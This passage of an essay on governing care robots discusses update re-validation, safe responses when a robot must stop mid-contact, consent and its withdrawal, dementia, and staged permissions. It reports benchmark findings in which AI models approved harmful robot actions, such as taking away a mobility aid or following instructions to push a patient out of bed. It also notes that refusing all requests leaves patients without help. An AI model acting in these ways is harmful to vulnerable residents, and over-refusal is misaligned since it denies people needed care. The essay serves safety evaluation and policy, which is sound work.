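A software update can make much of this evidence obsolete. When a maker retrains the model that controls the arms, any movement might change, including ones the update wasn't meant to affect, and all the earlier lifts were done by the old version. A company with 100 robots and monthly updates would never reach 300,000 lifts on one version, because each version would do only about 120,000 before being replaced.

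When the model is updated, evidence about an unchanged clutch or force controller could still apply, which is another reason to keep these parts separate from the model. The maker could repeat the simulations and dummy tests on the new version, then give it to a few supervised users before everyone else. The FDA already lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit planned changes for review in advance. Advance review could save time on a small correction, but a newly trained lifting program should go back to a carer's supervision.

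### When standing still is dangerous

Robots that work near people usually stop when something goes wrong. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google presents this kind of stop as a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. The rule suits a robot tidying a room, but it would prevent a robot from ever starting to wash someone, because that person would always be nearby.

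Stopping can also injure someone once contact has begun. If a robot freezes with a fork in a person's mouth, she cannot close her lips or turn her head safely, so the safe response depends on what the robot is holding.

| When the fault occurs | Danger of standing still | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fork or spoon in the mouth | Choking, or prongs against the palate | Stop pushing, yield to her movements, withdraw slowly along the same path |
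| Sleeve halfway up an arm | Trapped or twisted arm | Slacken the cloth, then let go of it |
| Robot holding up a forearm | Strained shoulder | Lower the arm onto a support, then release it |
| Person leaning on the robot | Fall if she loses balance | Lock the wheels, keep the handle firm, call for help |
| Person in the robot's arms | Pressure injury, or a drop when power runs out | Lower her to the nearest bed or chair, then release her |

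*Illustrative responses; a maker would have to test them for each robot and person.*

All but the simplest of these responses need power and control after the fault. A lifting robot should therefore have a reserve battery, a simple backup controller that can lower a person without the main model, and a manual release that one carer can operate. Patient hoists commonly have a way to lower someone in an emergency. A two-legged robot would also have to keep its balance throughout, which is a strong reason to put lifting robots on wheels.

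The robot also has to detect which stage of the task it has reached. Judging by Google's figures, a general AI model probably shouldn't decide this alone. In Hansen and Xu's tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of a task had been reached 57.4% of the time, and its average error in timing a key event in a video was 0.96 seconds. Even at a very slow 0.09 metres per second, a robot's hand would travel almost 9 cm in that time. The videos did not show care, but force sensors and joint positions would still be a safer basis for choosing how to let go of someone. The CHIRON team has developed preliminary models that detect the stages of standing up from the robot's sensor data, but it describes results for only two people's patterns.

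Testers should interrupt the robot throughout the task, because a response that works at the start of a lift may fail over the gap between bed and chair. Testing five kinds of fault at 20 points in a lift, with 50 repeats of each combination, would take 5,000 trials. This is tedious but feasible, and using a dummy avoids the risk of dropping a person.

### Consent, and changing one's mind

A resident should consent separately to each task a robot does for her, because agreeing to have it in her room doesn't mean agreeing to let it wash her. Before she consents, she should see the robot do the task and feel the contact on her hand or arm. She should also know who can see through its cameras, whether a remote operator might take control, and how long a carer would take to come instead. Her consent may not be very free if the only alternative is to stay dirty until evening.

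The person must also be able to withdraw permission during the task. The robot should respond to a spoken "stop", but also to a button, a head movement, or an arm that pulls away, because people may have a mouthful of food or be unable to speak. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with both a safety controller and a chatbot. In a system like this, a command to stop should go straight to the safety controller, without the chatbot asking for confirmation first, because a sleeve may be hurting the person.

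A robot can't safely release a resident the moment she withdraws consent in the middle of a lift, so she and her carer should agree before the first lift what it will do when she says "stop". Usually it will lower her to the nearest safe surface. They should rehearse this, since a person who says "stop" and then feels herself moving may think the robot has ignored her. After any withdrawal, the robot shouldn't resume until someone has asked her again and she has agreed.

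People with dementia need a different procedure. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, a person's ability to decide depends on the decision and when it is made. A man may be able to choose between a robot and a nurse in the morning but not in the evening. If he can't decide, others have to act in his best interests and take account of his wishes and feelings. A person in the early stages of dementia could record whether she would accept a robot's help later, though she might feel differently by then.

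The robot shouldn't continue while a resident struggles, even if a relative has agreed to the contact. If he pulls away, grimaces or cries out, the robot should treat this as a refusal, end the contact safely and call a carer. Holding him while he resists would be restraint, and a person who knows him must decide whether that is justified. This rule will sometimes stop a wash he would have accepted a minute later. That is a real drawback, but the robot can try again after breakfast, whereas continuing may frighten him so much that he won't let anyone wash him for the rest of the day.

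Early trials will probably exclude people with dementia because they can't reliably report pain. If later trials also exclude them, the evidence won't cover many of the residents who need the most help. Once the robot has a good record with other users, researchers could include people with dementia and have a familiar carer stay beside them, ready to take over.

### Tests of an AI model's judgment

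A general-purpose robot also needs to recognise which requests are dangerous. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is the main series of tests for this. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which models judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The questions come partly from hospital injury reports and partly from photographs with hazards added by AI. The best combination of model and written rules matched human judgments 84.3% of the time.

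Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added video and tests of whether models respect a robot's physical limits. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in September 2025.

| Task in ASIMOV-2.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three large models |
| Recognise whether a written risk is severe | 88.7%, average of the same models |
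| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% for the best model |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% for the best model |
| Obey a robot's physical limits when choosing objects in an image | Models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75% of cases |

The scores fell as the questions moved from describing a danger to responding to it. Two of the large models were 27 and 40 percentage points less accurate on video than on text. Smaller, faster models, which are more practical to run inside a robot, generally did worse. More time for reasoning helped all of them, and training on physical limits produced models that beat every other model tested.

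Hansen and Xu report that a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is significantly better at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In July 2026, Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. These skills are closer to what care requires. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

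Researchers outside Google have tested how chatbots judge requests that a robot should refuse. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots from December 2023 to rate 31 harmful tasks. Each chatbot rated between one and ten of the tasks acceptable. The only task that all four rated acceptable was taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission.

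The models may have treated that request as tidying up, but moving a wheelchair to the corner leaves its owner unable to get to the toilet. A rule against touching people wouldn't prevent this, because the robot would touch only the wheelchair. The experiment ran each test once on models that are now obsolete, so it can't show how often current robots would make this mistake. It does show that tests for care robots should cover harm to people's independence as well as their bodies.

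In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models for a simulated hospital robot with 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an emergency alarm. On average, the models produced an unethical response to 54.4% of them. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with openly available weights. Extra training on medical material made no significant difference. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in most models, so some would probably do better in normal use. They also paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one, because a robot that refuses everything would avoid these harms but leave patients without help.

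None of these scores can justify letting a robot touch someone. A model may correctly answer that a firm grip can tear an older person's skin and still control a hand that grips too firmly. Nakao and Takemoto judged only the written plans and assumed that the robot would carry them out correctly. The tests are also too small to rule out rare injuries. Even after a perfect score on ASIMOV-2.0's 319 written scenarios, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, assuming future situations resembled the test. Azeem and colleagues likewise say that zero failures wouldn't show that a deployed system is safe.

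Google doesn't treat its scores as permission for care work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a model card, tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare. For an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that stopping when people come near is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature. A poor score can still be a good reason to refuse permission. If a model would take away a resident's walking frame when asked, it shouldn't choose tasks in her room, even if the robot handles her gently.

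Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show a general model to be safe everywhere, it may be appropriate to validate robots for particular operating conditions instead. This is close to graded permission. The model could choose among a few tested actions, while separate controls enforced limits on whom the robot touches, where and how hard.

### Preventing permission from creeping

Critics of graded permission can accept all these tests and still expect staff shortages and commercial pressure to weaken the conditions. A maker also has an incentive to describe a big change as a small update. Each new step creates customers who depend on the robot, which makes it harder to withdraw.

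Some safeguards could be built into the robot. It could store a list of permitted tasks and people that neither staff nor the learned model could edit. It could refuse to start a lift unless a trained carer's badge is nearby, though someone will eventually leave a badge near the robot and defeat this check. Permissions could expire after a year or a major update, and a serious injury could suspend the task across the whole fleet until investigators found the cause.

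Other safeguards have to come from outside the company. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that the researchers behind the mobility-aid test want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. One of them, Rumaisa Azeem, said in PsyPost's *LLM powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* that AI directing robots around vulnerable people should meet standards "at least as high as those for a new medical device". The body that grants each new step should not earn more for approving it. It should also set minimum staffing, so that a care home can't cite permission to wash forearms as a reason to cut the night shift.

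Conditions can also be too strict. In the trial of exoskeletons at home, the rule requiring a companion often kept veterans from using the device at all. Whoever reviews a permission should therefore be able to relax its conditions as well as tighten them, using the same logs. But relaxing a condition is safe only if somebody can reverse the decision, and in a private home with no inspector or regular carer, there may be nobody who can.
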